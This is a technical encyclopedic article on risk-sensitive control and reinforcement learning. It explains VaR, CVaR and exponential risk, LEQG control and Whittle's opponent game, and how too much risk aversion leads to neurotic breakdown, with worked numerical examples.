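# Risk-sensitive control and reinforcement learning, and how excessive caution stops a controller from acting

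## What does it mean for a controller to be averse to risk?

Risk-sensitive control is a branch of control theory in which a controller chooses actions based on the whole spread of their possible results, rather than only the average, as in ordinary control. A controller is any rule or program that steers a system over time, such as a thermostat, the software that operates the valves in a storm-drain network, or the planner in a self-driving car. Engineers call a controller risk-averse if it gives extra weight to the bad end of the spread. Such a controller accepts a somewhat worse average in exchange for rarer or milder disasters.

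Risk aversion has two main mathematical forms. The older one weights large costs exponentially. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, date its use in control to 1972, when Howard and Matheson applied it to systems with finitely many states. Jacobson extended it to linear systems a year later, and Peter Whittle and colleagues developed the theory further through the 1980s and 1990s. The newer form takes the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. It comes from finance and operations research, where researchers began working on how to optimise it only around 2000.

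Each form contains a number that sets how cautious the controller is. If a designer sets that number too high, the controller may stop acting altogether, or perform no better than if it had stopped.

### The parts of a control problem

The survey by Wang and Chapman (2021), *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describes a controlled system with one equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state of the system at time t, such as the water levels in a city's storm tanks. The action u is what the controller does, such as opening a valve. The disturbance w is an outside influence that nobody controls, such as rain. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the controller has observed so far.

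Each step has a cost that depends on the state and the action, and the last state may add a final cost. The total cost, C, is the sum of these, and it is random because the disturbances are random. Each policy therefore determines a probability distribution over total costs, so choosing between policies means choosing between distributions.

Much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs. The controller aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards discounted. A return is a cost with its sign reversed, so the problem is essentially the same, except that the bad tail is the low end.

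In classical control the designer has a model, meaning f and the probabilities of the disturbances, and can compute a policy before the system runs. In reinforcement learning the program, called the agent, lacks the model and has to learn from trials, real or simulated. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a simulated wheeled robot must drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. Its state includes its speed and distance readings, its actions are the torques on its two wheels, and it learns from the costs it incurs. Even if a good policy exists, an agent like this may never come across it, which cannot happen to a designer with a full model.

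Ranking distributions requires a risk measure, which is a rule that turns a random cost into a single number. The simplest is the mean, and a controller that uses it is risk-neutral. At the other extreme, a controller can judge each policy by the largest cost that any permitted disturbance could produce. Wang and Chapman place risk aversion between these two.

A one-step problem from Smith and Chapman shows how the risk measure changes the action. The controller picks a number u, a disturbance w with mean 0 and variance 1 follows, and the cost is u² + (w + u)². The mean cost is 1 + 2u², so a risk-neutral controller picks u = 0. But w has a skewness of −0.5, so its extreme values tend to be negative, and a small positive u offsets them. As u rises from 0, the variance of the cost changes by 4u² − 2u, which is lowest at u = 0.25. There the variance is 0.25 lower than at u = 0 and the mean is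 0.125 higher. A controller that penalizes variance picks a u between 0 and 0.25, and a larger penalty brings it closer to 0.25. Caution makes the controller act in this problem, though it sometimes leads to passivity in others.

### Three ways to measure a bad tail

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

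With α = 5%, value at risk marks the point where the worst 5% of cases begin, but it doesn't measure how bad those cases are. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call it the industry standard in finance and warn that it can fail to reveal very large losses beyond the threshold.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Two formulas give the same number:

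CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_s(C) ds = min over s of { s + (1/α) E[max(C − s, 0)] }

A smaller α means more aversion. At α = 1 the average runs over all outcomes and CVaR is the mean; as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case. (Many authors label CVaR by 1 − α, so that their "95%" is 5% here.)

Exponential risk, or entropic risk, takes a different route:

ρ_θ(C) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

The exponential magnifies large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back to the units of cost. The controller is averse to risk when θ is positive, and becomes more averse as θ grows. Föllmer and Weber show that this measure also ranges from the mean, as θ approaches 0, to the worst case, as θ goes to infinity.

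For small θ there is a simple approximation. Expand exp(θC) as 1 + θC + θ²C²/2, take the expectation, then expand the logarithm to the same order. The θ² terms combine into E[C²] − E[C]², which is the variance, and division by θ leaves

ρ_θ(C) ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C)

So a mildly risk-averse controller penalizes each unit of variance by θ/2. This is the usual explanation of θ, but it holds only while θ is small for the costs in question. The right-hand side is also not a safe replacement for the left. Wang and Chapman give an example with a penalty of 4 per unit of variance. A cost spread evenly between −1 and 1 then scores 4/3, while a certain cost of 1.2 scores 1.2. The formula therefore prefers the certain cost, even though it is always the higher of the two.

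### Ten for certain, or a small chance of a hundred

Suppose a delivery robot's controller can choose a slow detour or a shortcut across a road where the robot occasionally gets hit. The detour always costs 10. The shortcut costs 100 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. The expected costs are 10 and 5, so a risk-neutral controller takes the shortcut.

Every measure above gives the certain option a risk of exactly 10. What varies is the score of the gamble.

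| Measure | Setting | Risk of the gamble | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 5 | gamble |
| VaR | α = 5% | 0 | gamble |
| VaR | α = 4% | 100 | certain cost |
| CVaR | α = 50% | 10 | tie |
| CVaR | α = 10% | 50 | certain cost |
| CVaR | α = 5% | 100 | certain cost |
| Exponential | θ = 0.01 | 8.2 | gamble |
| Exponential | θ = 0.0137 | 10 | tie |
| Exponential | θ = 0.05 | 42 | certain cost |
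| Exponential | θ = 0.1 | 70 | certain cost |

The CVaR rows can be checked by hand. The worst 10% of outcomes are the 5% that cost 100 and another 5% that cost nothing, so their average cost is 50. In the worst 50%, a tenth of the outcomes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is 10. For any α of 5% or more, the CVaR of this gamble is 5/α.

The outcomes have to be split in this way. Enwerem and colleagues use a common shorthand that defines CVaR as the mean cost given that the cost is at or above VaR. This works for continuous distributions but not for this gamble. At α = 10% the gamble's VaR is 0 and every outcome is at or above 0, so the shorthand gives the plain mean of 5 instead of the correct 50. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, resolved this confusion for distributions in which single outcomes have positive probability, as in any problem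 with a small number of possible accidents.

VaR behaves worst. It moves from 0 to 100 as α slips below 5%, with nothing in between.

Under exponential risk, the gamble and the certain cost of 10 tie when 0.95 + 0.05 exp(100θ) = exp(10θ), which happens near θ = 0.0137. The gamble's variance is 475, so the small-θ approximation of its risk is 5 + 237.5θ. This reaches 10 at θ = 0.021, about 50% higher than the true value. The approximation uses only the mean and variance, so it misses the skew that rare disasters almost always produce. A designer who chose θ by the weight it puts on variance would get a more cautious controller than intended.

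### Why CVaR is "coherent" and exponential risk is not

The term comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have. Restated for costs, they are:

- Monotonicity: a cost that is at least as large as another in every case has at least as large a risk.
- Translation: a fixed amount added to the cost adds the same amount to the risk.
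- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: a cost multiplied by a positive number has its risk multiplied by that number.

CVaR has all four, and Acerbi and Tasche proved it for lumpy distributions as well as smooth ones. VaR lacks subadditivity, as two independent copies of the gamble show. At α = 5% each copy has a VaR of 0. Together they cost at least 100 with probability 9.75%, so their joint VaR is 100, and two risks that each scored nothing add up to a large one. The joint CVaR is 105, well under the sum of 200. (Papers still slip on this point: *R2L* (2025), on reliable reinforcement learning, lists VaR among the coherent measures.)

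Exponential risk has the first two properties. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) point out that only linear and exponential utility functions have the translation property. But exponential risk lacks the scaling property. Wang and Chapman give the example of a cost that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8. At θ = 1, the exponential risk of the doubled cost is 3.81, while twice the risk of the original is 3.73. The same example shows that exponential risk is not subadditive, since doubling a cost is adding it to a copy of itself.

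Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying θ by ten. At θ = 0.01 the controller in the example gambles, because the gamble scores 8.2 and the certain cost scores 10. Suppose the same costs are expressed in a unit one tenth the size, so that the choice is between 100 for certain and a 5% chance of 1,000, with θ unchanged. The gamble now scores about 700 against 100, and the controller takes the certain cost, even though the actual costs are the same. A value of θ therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the costs, and anyone who rescales a cost function without rescaling θ can accidentally make a controller far more cautious. The parameter α is a pure fraction, so it does not need to be rescaled with the costs.

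Incoherence is not a flaw in itself. Föllmer and Weber find the scaling property questionable because it makes an acceptable risk acceptable at any size. A firm that would let one robot cross the road might well refuse to risk a thousand robots on a single crossing with the same odds. Exponential risk belongs to their wider class of convex risk measures, which also never penalise diversification but let risk grow faster than the stakes.

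Exponential risk is also much faster to compute than CVaR. A controller can minimise the exponential risk of a total cost by working backwards one step at a time, considering only the current state. Minimising the CVaR of a total cost generally requires some record of the past as well, which is one reason some designers apply a tail measure afresh at every step (the nested version) instead of once to the total (the static version). On a simulated stormwater system, Wang and Chapman report 10 minutes of computing for exponential risk and 136 hours for CVaR, on the same 30 cores. They had not tuned the code for speed, but tuning would hardly close a gap of about 800 times.

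### Known odds and unknown odds

So far we have treated the 5% as known. In practice it is an estimate and may be wrong. Risk, in the narrow sense, means that the probabilities are known and only the outcome is uncertain. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which, as Föllmer and Weber put it, probabilities are unavailable or do not even make sense.

Behaviour alone does not reveal whether a controller is averse to risk or overestimates the chance of an accident. A controller that takes the certain cost of 10 may be sure that the chance is 5% and still refuse the gamble because it is averse to risk. It may also be risk-neutral but have a model that puts the chance at 12%, in which case it refuses because it expects the gamble to cost more on average. More data can correct the model but will not remove the aversion. The data also comes slowly, since after 20 tries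 at the gamble there is a 36% chance that an agent has never seen the cost of 100. Reinforcement learning therefore has both problems together, and Enwerem and colleagues note that a cost distribution estimated from samples mixes the real randomness of the costs with the error of a finite sample.

The two ideas are closely related mathematically. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard result that CVaR is itself a worst case over models. For costs, it is the highest mean cost under any alternative model that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 10%, the alternative model can multiply probabilities by up to ten, so the 5% accident becomes a 50% accident and the mean cost becomes 50, as in the table. At α = 5%, the accident becomes certain. Exponential risk can be interpreted similarly, with a penalty on the distance from the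 original model instead of a hard limit.

A designer can thus use risk aversion to guard against a faulty model, and the result shows how pessimistic a model the chosen α corresponds to. However, no choice of α protects against an accident to which the original model gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

### Four ways to fail

Too much risk aversion can disable a controller in four ways, each with a different cause. Exponential risk can become infinite under every policy once θ is large enough, which Whittle called neurotic breakdown. A safety constraint can be so strict that no policy satisfies it. If the problem includes a null action, such as standing still or placing no bet, that action can become optimal. Finally, a learning agent can fail to find a good cautious policy because of how it trains, even though one exists.

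## How does an exponential cost make a controller pessimistic?

A controller that minimises an exponential cost acts like a risk-neutral controller designed for worse disturbances than average. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, this equivalence is exact, and a designer can calculate how much worse those disturbances are, which depends on the risk-sensitivity parameter θ.

The result took about a decade to emerge after Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found that the best controller for a linear system is still linear but now depends on the covariance of the noise. In the risk-neutral problem it does not. There a designer can pretend that every disturbance takes its mean value, plan accordingly, and still get the best policy. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, and under an exponential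 cost it fails. Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve a game with a second player. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, then recovered a modified certainty equivalence and extended the theory to controllers that see the state only through noisy measurements. (Whittle's θ has the opposite sign to the one here.)

### One integral

The course slides Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* set out the LEQG problem as follows:

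x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), with w(t) ~ N(0, W)

C = Σ ½(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) + ½x(T)ᵀQ_T x(T)

The target is x = 0. The matrices Q and Q_T penalize deviations from it, R penalizes control effort, and W is the noise covariance. The designer wants the policy with the lowest exponential risk ρ_θ(C).

The solution rests on one integral, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose the next state z is Gaussian with mean m and variance W, and the cost from then on is ½Pz² for some positive number P. To find its exponential risk we need the average of exp(θPz²/2), so the integrand is, up to a constant,

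exp(θPz²/2) × exp(−(z − m)²/2W)

The first factor grows as z moves away from zero and the second shrinks. As long as 1/W is larger than θP, the second wins and the product is another bell curve. (If it is not larger, the integral is infinite, which is where neurotic breakdown comes from.) Completing the square shows that the new curve has its centre at m/(1 − θPW) and its variance is W/(1 − θPW). Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives

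ρ_θ(½Pz²) = ½P̃m² − (1/2θ) log(1 − θPW), where P̃ = P/(1 − θPW)

The mean cost, for comparison, is ½Pm² + ½PW. In both expressions the last term does not involve m, so the controller cannot influence it. The difference that matters is that P̃ has replaced P, and P̃ is larger. In several dimensions the same steps give

P̃ = P + θP(W⁻¹ − θP)⁻¹P

### Working backwards from the end

Let V_t(x) be the lowest exponential risk of the remaining cost, starting from state x at time t. A designer can compute it backwards because exponential risk has a convenient property, which Al Ahdab and Leth (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, state in general form: replacing the later costs by their exponential risk, given what the controller will know by then, leaves the exponential risk of the total unchanged. Hence

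V_t(x) = min over u of { ½(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) + ρ_θ(V_{t+1}(Ax + Bu + w)) }

At the final time V is ½xᵀQ_T x. Now suppose that V_{t+1}(x) has the form ½(xᵀPx + r). The next state has mean Ax + Bu and covariance W, so by the formula above the controller has to minimise

½uᵀRu + ½(Ax + Bu)ᵀP̃(Ax + Bu)

plus terms that do not involve u. Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear rule, u = Kx, with the feedback gain

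K = −(R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

Substituting this back shows that V_t is quadratic too, with

P_t = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP̃(A + BK)

r_t = r − (1/θ) log det(I − θPW)

The designer repeats these steps back to time 0. They are the Riccati recursion for the risk-neutral problem with one extra step that turns P into P̃, apart from r, which records cost and doesn't affect the policy. As θ approaches 0, P̃ approaches P and the recursion becomes the risk-neutral one.

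Suppose the state is a single number and A, B, Q, Q_T, R and W all equal 1. At the last step, the risk-neutral gain is −0.5. With θ = 0.25, P̃ is 1.33 and the gain is −0.57. Far from the end, the gains settle at −0.62 for the risk-neutral controller and −0.76 for the risk-averse one, which means the first removes 62% of any deviation at each step and the second removes 76%.

Here, a risk-averse controller puts more effort into correcting deviations, because the noise arrives whatever the controller does and leaving a deviation alone is dangerous. Caution can instead reduce action when acting is itself the source of the risk, as with a bet.

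The recursion is this simple because the cost penalises the final state without fixing its covariance. *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (Cherian, Isik and Halder, 2026) instead requires the final state to have a prescribed covariance. The best controller is still linear, but the designer must find its starting matrix by solving an implicit equation numerically. The risk-neutral version has a closed formula when the noise and the control enter through the same channels. Even in that case, Cherian and colleagues prove that a unique solution exists only for θ near zero. In their example of a point mass under a noisy force, raising θ from −1 to 1 reduces the spread of the state along the way.

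### An imaginary opponent

Whittle gave the recursion a more vivid reading, which Moehle (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, summarises as a game between a planner and "nature". Nature picks the disturbances, and for a risk-averse planner nature is hostile. But implausible disturbances cost nature a fee. It maximises

C − (1/2θ) Σ wᵀW⁻¹w

while the planner minimises the same quantity. A disturbance of two standard deviations costs four times as much as a disturbance of one. The parameter θ sets the price level: the higher it is, the more bad luck the opponent can afford.

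The one-dimensional problem shows that this is the same calculation as before. The opponent chooses w to maximise ½P(m + w)² − w²/(2θW), where the second term is a penalty on the disturbance. The best choice, w = θPWm/(1 − θPW), moves the state to m/(1 − θPW), which is the centre of the bell curve in the integral. The opponent's net payoff is ½P̃m². In the example above, with m = 1 at the last step, the opponent adds a disturbance of 0.33, which raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.89. Subtracting the penalty of 0.22 leaves a net payoff of 0.67, which is half of P̃.

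Under the modified certainty equivalence principle, the controller plans as if the disturbances will take the values the opponent would choose, then applies the first action of that plan. As θ approaches 0, the penalty for moving disturbances away from their means becomes prohibitive, so the opponent leaves them there and the ordinary principle returns. When θ is negative, the opponent instead chooses disturbances that help the controller.

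The imagined opponent pushes the state further in the direction it has already strayed, in proportion to the deviation, and does nothing when m = 0. An LEQG controller therefore plans for no bad luck when the state is on target, and becomes more pessimistic as the state drifts away.

If the controller cannot observe the state exactly, its estimate of the state also becomes pessimistic. *iRiSC*, a 2021 method for nonlinear systems, builds on Whittle's treatment of this case and splits the problem at the present state. A "past stress" combines the costs so far with the implausibility, given the measurements, of the histories that could have led to that state. A "future stress" does the same for what is to come. The controller then acts as if it were in the state with the worst combined stress, which may not be the most likely one.

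The opponent also links LEQG to H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that uses no probabilities and limits the damage that any disturbance of a given size can do. Al Ahdab and Leth recount that researchers connected H-infinity control with long-run LEQG control in the late 1980s. Their own paper proves an exact match between exponential risk and a deterministic worst-case game for a wider class of systems, including some whose states can never be negative, provided the disturbances enter the dynamics and the costs linearly.

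### Distorted odds

The opponent can also choose probabilities instead of disturbances. This version needs neither linear dynamics nor Gaussian noise. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, build on a duality that, for a cost C with probabilities p, amounts to

ρ_θ(C) = max over q of { E_q[C] − (1/θ) D(q‖p) }

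Here q is any alternative set of probabilities, and D(q‖p) is the relative entropy, the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. Exponential risk is thus the maximum, over all alternative models, of the expected cost minus a penalty for differing from the original model. The worst model multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θC)/E[exp(θC)], which makes high-cost outcomes more likely and low-cost outcomes less likely.

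The delivery robot's shortcut from the previous section has a 5% chance of an accident that costs 100. At θ = 0.0137, where the robot is indifferent between the shortcut and a certain cost of 10, the worst model raises the chance of an accident to 17%. The expected cost under that model is 17.2, and subtracting the penalty of 7.2 gives the certain cost of 10. At θ = 0.05, the chance rises to 89%, and the risk is the expected cost of 88.7 minus a penalty of 46.2, or 42.5.

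Exponential risk puts no fixed limit on how much its worst model can multiply an outcome's probability, whereas CVaR limits the factor to 1/α. A rare outcome can therefore become far more likely in that model if its cost is high enough. This makes the measure sensitive to the far tail of the original model, where the designer usually has the least data.

In the LEQG problem the two readings coincide. Lleo and Runggaldier let the opponent shift the mean of the Gaussian noise by an amount γ. The relative entropy of that shift is ½γᵀW⁻¹γ, which, divided by θ, is the fee in Whittle's game. (The exact worst model also widens the noise, but this changes only the constant r and leaves the policy alone.)

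Lleo and Runggaldier use the duality to allow for exploration. A learning agent has to try actions that its current policy would not choose, so they add Gaussian noise to the control and let the opponent shift the mean of that noise too. In a follow-up on portfolio management, *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Lleo and Runggaldier (2026) derive an upper limit on how widely the investor may explore. The limit falls as θ rises, as the assets become more volatile and as the time between trades lengthens, and it disappears as θ approaches 0. It is part of a set of conditions that guarantee a solution, so it does not prove that wider exploration is harmful. Still, it suggests that an agent's risk aversion can restrict its experiments before it has learned anything.

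### What the caution buys

The Stanford slides apply the recursion to a chain of states. The cost includes only control effort and the final value of the last state. Further along the chain, control effort is penalized more heavily and the noise is weaker. The table compares controllers designed for three values of θ on the same measures.

| θ used in the design | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Exponential risk at θ = 1.25 | Exponential risk at θ = 2 |
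|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3202 | 0.3866 | 0.5106 | 1.0616 |
| 1.25 | 0.3347 | 0.3543 | 0.4740 | 0.7918 |
| 2 | 0.3858 | 0.3475 | 0.5099 | 0.7353 |

(The slides also print the last mean as 0.3885, so one of the two has its digits swapped.)

Increasing the controller's θ from 0 to 1.25 raises the mean cost by 4.5% and cuts the standard deviation by 8%. Increasing it further to 2 raises the mean by another 15% but cuts the standard deviation by only 2%. The second increase mainly makes extreme costs less likely, which lowers the exponential risk at θ = 2 but barely changes the standard deviation. For the risk-neutral controller at θ = 2, approximating the exponential risk from the mean and variance gives 0.47, less than half the true value of 1.0616.

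The column for θ = 1.25 shows how much a designer can lose by being too cautious. If 1.25 is the right level of risk aversion, the matching controller scores 0.4740, a controller that ignores risk scores 0.5106, and one tuned to θ = 2 scores 0.5099. Overshooting loses almost all the benefit of caution, even though the controller still works normally.

Teng, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, find similar diminishing returns when they penalise variance directly. They derive an exact formula for the variance of a discounted quadratic cost and use it to design steering controllers for a simulated vehicle. As the weight on variance rises from 0 to 0.2, the variance falls from about 630 to about 220. Beyond a weight of 2 it barely moves, while the mean cost keeps rising. Here too the more variance-averse controllers steer harder, with the gain on sideways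 position growing from 1.26 at zero weight to 1.92 at a weight of 0.2 and 3.79 at a weight of 50. Large sideways deviations become rarer as the weight rises, but large errors in heading are rarest at a moderate weight, so the extra steering is not safer in every respect.

They also compare their controllers with LEQG controllers on the same vehicle, and find that the LEQG ones are inefficient because another controller has a lower mean cost for the same variance. LEQG controllers minimise exponential risk, which takes account of the skew and the tail as well as the variance, so they need not be the best when judged only by mean and variance. The finding matters to a designer who cares about variance itself and has been using LEQG as a convenient substitute for controlling it directly.

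### Constraints, prices and pedestrians

Real controllers face hard limits, such as a battery's capacity, which the Riccati recursion cannot handle. The usual remedy is model predictive control. At each step, the controller replaces the uncertain quantities with forecasts, plans the whole horizon subject to the constraints, applies the first action and then plans again. Moehle keeps this scheme but replaces the forecasts with the values the opponent chooses.

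For noise that need not be Gaussian, the method requires a new fee. Moehle uses the rate function from large deviations theory:

I(w) = max over y of { wᵀy − log E[exp(yᵀw′)] }

where w′ is the random noise and w is the value the opponent wants. The function is zero at the mean and rises as w becomes less plausible, and for Gaussian noise it reduces to Whittle's ½wᵀW⁻¹w. Let C*(w) be the lowest cost available to a planner who knows all the disturbances w in advance. The controller looks for the w that maximises C*(w) − I(w)/θ, plans against it, takes the first action and repeats.

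Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard, so Moehle approximates it by alternating two steps. The first solves the planning problem for the current guess of the disturbances w. This also gives a value λ for each moment, which is how much the total cost would rise per unit of extra disturbance. The second step uses these values to update the guess. With Gaussian noise the update is w = θWλ, so the controller plans for the worst disturbances at the moments when they would raise the total cost most.

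For LEQG problems this gives the optimal policy. With constraints or other kinds of noise it is a heuristic. For any w, no policy can achieve an exponential risk below C*(w) − I(w)/θ, so a designer can check how far the heuristic might be from optimal.

Moehle tests the method on a 5 kWh home battery that starts half full. The controller plans two days in 300 steps. Grid power costs 15 cents per kWh at night, 40 cents between 13:00 and 19:00, and 25 cents otherwise. Demand is low in the morning, negative in the afternoon because of solar panels, and high in the evening, with Gaussian noise throughout. The risk-neutral controller starts charging the battery in the morning and relies on the afternoon sun to finish charging it. With θ = 2, the controller plans for no surplus sun, so it fills the battery completely in the morning. In a simulated run with zero noise, this pessimism is misplaced,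 and the house has more stored energy in the afternoon than it needs.

Across many random outcomes, though, the controllers with θ = 2 and θ = 5 make very high bills less likely, and their average bill is about the same as the risk-neutral controller's. This is possible because the risk-neutral controller does not minimise the average bill here. Once there are constraints, planning for the mean disturbance is only a heuristic too, and Moehle suspects that it sometimes leaves the house with an empty battery when power is most expensive. In the unconstrained problem, the risk-neutral controller is optimal on average, so caution raises the average cost, as in the Stanford example. The battery result therefore reflects the weakness of ordinary predictive control more than a general property of risk aversion.

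A robot's movements change what the people around it are likely to do. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control for Interaction-Aware Planning* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) models this with a system that switches at random between several linear modes, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The possible futures form a branching tree, and the controller minimises the exponential risk over its branches. The sign of θ determines whether the robot plans pessimistically, as if people will get in its way, or optimistically, as if they will cooperate. As θ grows, the pessimistic plan approaches a plan against the worst branch. Because the tree has finitely many branches, the exponential risk of a plan can never exceed the cost of its worst branch, however large θ becomes. An LEQG controller has no such limit, because Gaussian noise has no worst case.

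## What is neurotic breakdown, and when does it occur?

Neurotic breakdown is Whittle's name for the point at which the exponential risk becomes infinite under every policy. As θ approaches this point, an LEQG controller acts more and more forcefully, and eventually too much, rather than freezing as the name suggests. At the breakdown point, the objective can no longer rank policies because they all score infinity, so doing nothing scores no better than any other policy.

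### A single step

The simplest example comes from *Risk Sensitive Utility*. An object lies at a distance x from its target. The controller moves it by u towards the target, a Gaussian shock w with mean 0 and variance Σ then displaces it, and the cost is

C = ½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)²]

R is the price of effort and S is the price of missing the target. To find the exponential risk we have to average exp(θC) over all shocks. In that integral, w appears in the exponent as

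½(θS − 1/Σ)w² + θS(x − u)w

The average is finite only while the first term is negative, as with the integral behind the Riccati recursion, so θ must stay below 1/(SΣ). No action can change this limit, because the choice of u affects only the second term. At θ = 1/(SΣ), even u = x, which removes the second term, leaves a constant integrand, whose integral over the whole line is infinite.

In the game against an imaginary opponent, a large shock w raises the controller's cost by about ½Sw², and the opponent incurs a penalty of w²/(2θΣ). When θ is above 1/(SΣ), the penalty is smaller than the increase in cost, so the opponent gains by making the shock larger without limit.

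Below the threshold, the best control is

u = Sx/(S + R − θΣSR)

When R, S and Σ all equal 1, the correction is x/(2 − θ). The risk-neutral controller (θ = 0) moves the object halfway to the target. The correction grows to two thirds of the distance at θ = 0.5 and 91% at θ = 0.9, and it approaches the full distance as θ approaches 1. The most risk-averse controller with a finite objective therefore acts about twice as strongly as the risk-neutral one.

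The costs themselves remain ordinary at the threshold. With u = x, the shock adds ½w² to the cost, an amount that averages 0.5 and exceeds 8 about once in 16,000 trials. The score is infinite because at θ = 1 the exponential weight cancels the rarity of large shocks, so shocks of 100 to 101 standard deviations contribute as much to it as shocks of 0 to 1. No simulation will ever produce such a large shock, and any estimate of the exponential risk from a finite number of trials is finite, so a designer who relies on simulation alone can miss the breakdown.

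### Why some notes give a larger threshold

*Risk Sensitive Utility*, which credits its material to a 2002 work by Whittle, puts the breakdown at a higher value:

(1/Σ)(1/S + 1/R)

With all the parameters equal to 1, this is 2 instead of 1. At this value, the denominator in the formula for u reaches zero and the control becomes infinite. A finite integral guarantees that θ is below 2, but the notes state the converse, that any θ below this value gives a finite integral. At θ = 1.5 the formula still gives u = 2x, which would carry the object past the target and leave it as far away on the other side. But the integral is infinite from θ = 1 upwards, so the formula no longer minimises anything.

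The larger value is correct for two neighbouring problems, which may be where it came from. In the first, the controller sees the shock before it acts. Its best response then costs ½(x + w)²RS/(R + S), and the exponential average of that cost stays finite up to the larger threshold. Moehle's lower bound on risk assumes a planner with this advance knowledge, so in the example the bound remains finite for θ between 1 and 2 even though the true risk is infinite. The same gap limits Whittle's certainty equivalence principle, which, as *iRiSC* explains, lets a designer swap the order of the controller's minimisation and the opponent's optimisation. The swap is safe here only below θ = 1, where the opponent's best shock is still finite.

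In the second problem the controller corrects continuously. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, study a point that drifts under noise for a fixed time, with a penalty on its final distance from a target. The threshold has the same two terms, and the control does become infinite there. They also find that agents with a larger θ apply a larger control.

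Dividing the single correction into N smaller ones connects the two cases, provided the total noise and the penalty for an evenly spread correction stay the same. With S and the totals equal to 1, the recursion gives a threshold of 2 − 1/N, which is 1 for one move, 1.5 for two and 1.9 for ten. A controller that can correct some of the noise's effect as it occurs tolerates more risk aversion than one that must make its whole correction in a single move.

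### Many steps

In the general LEQG problem, Stanford's condition for a finite objective is that W⁻¹ − θP stays positive definite at every step, where W is the noise covariance and P is the matrix from the backward recursion. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, gives the same condition and notes that it is more likely to fail when either the noise or θ is large. (Jang's cost has no factor of ½, so his 2θ is θ here.)

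Suppose again that the state is a single number and that A, B, Q, Q_T, R and W all equal 1. The recursion becomes

P_t = 1 + P/(1 + (1 − θ)P)

where P on the right belongs to the following step and the final P is 1. With one step to go, the condition is θ < 1. With two, P reaches (3 − θ)/(2 − θ), and the condition becomes θ² − 4θ + 2 > 0, so θ must be below 2 − √2, or 0.586. The limit is 0.519 for three steps and 0.504 for four, and it tends to 0.5 as the horizon grows. A value of θ that works in a short test can therefore break down on a longer task.

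Far from the end of a long task, P settles at ½[1 + √(1 + 4/(1 − θ))] and the feedback gain has size P − 1. The gain is the fraction of the current deviation that the controller removes at each step. The table shows how this steady controller behaves.

| θ | Gain | Variance of the state | Mean squared control | Mean cost per step | Exponential risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
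| 0.25 | 0.758 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 0.49 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

Between θ = 0 and the breakdown point, the mean squared control more than doubles and the mean cost rises by 24%, while the variance of the state falls by only 15%. The controller in the last row removes every deviation in full as soon as it appears. This is wasteful, but the controller works, and its average cost is modest even though its score is infinite.

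A program that runs the recursion without checking the condition will continue past the breakdown at θ = 0.5 and can return gains that overcorrect. At θ = 0.6 the gain is 1.16, which overshoots the target slightly. Above θ = 0.83 the gain exceeds 2, so each correction leaves the state on the opposite side of the target and further away than before, and the system becomes unstable.

The threshold for breakdown depends on how much the controller observes, as it did in the one-step example. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) considers a controller that fixes all its actions in advance. In the scalar problem, the paper's condition gives a threshold for θ of 1 for one step, 0.38 for two, 0.20 for three and 0.022 for ten. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows because noise accumulates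 without feedback.

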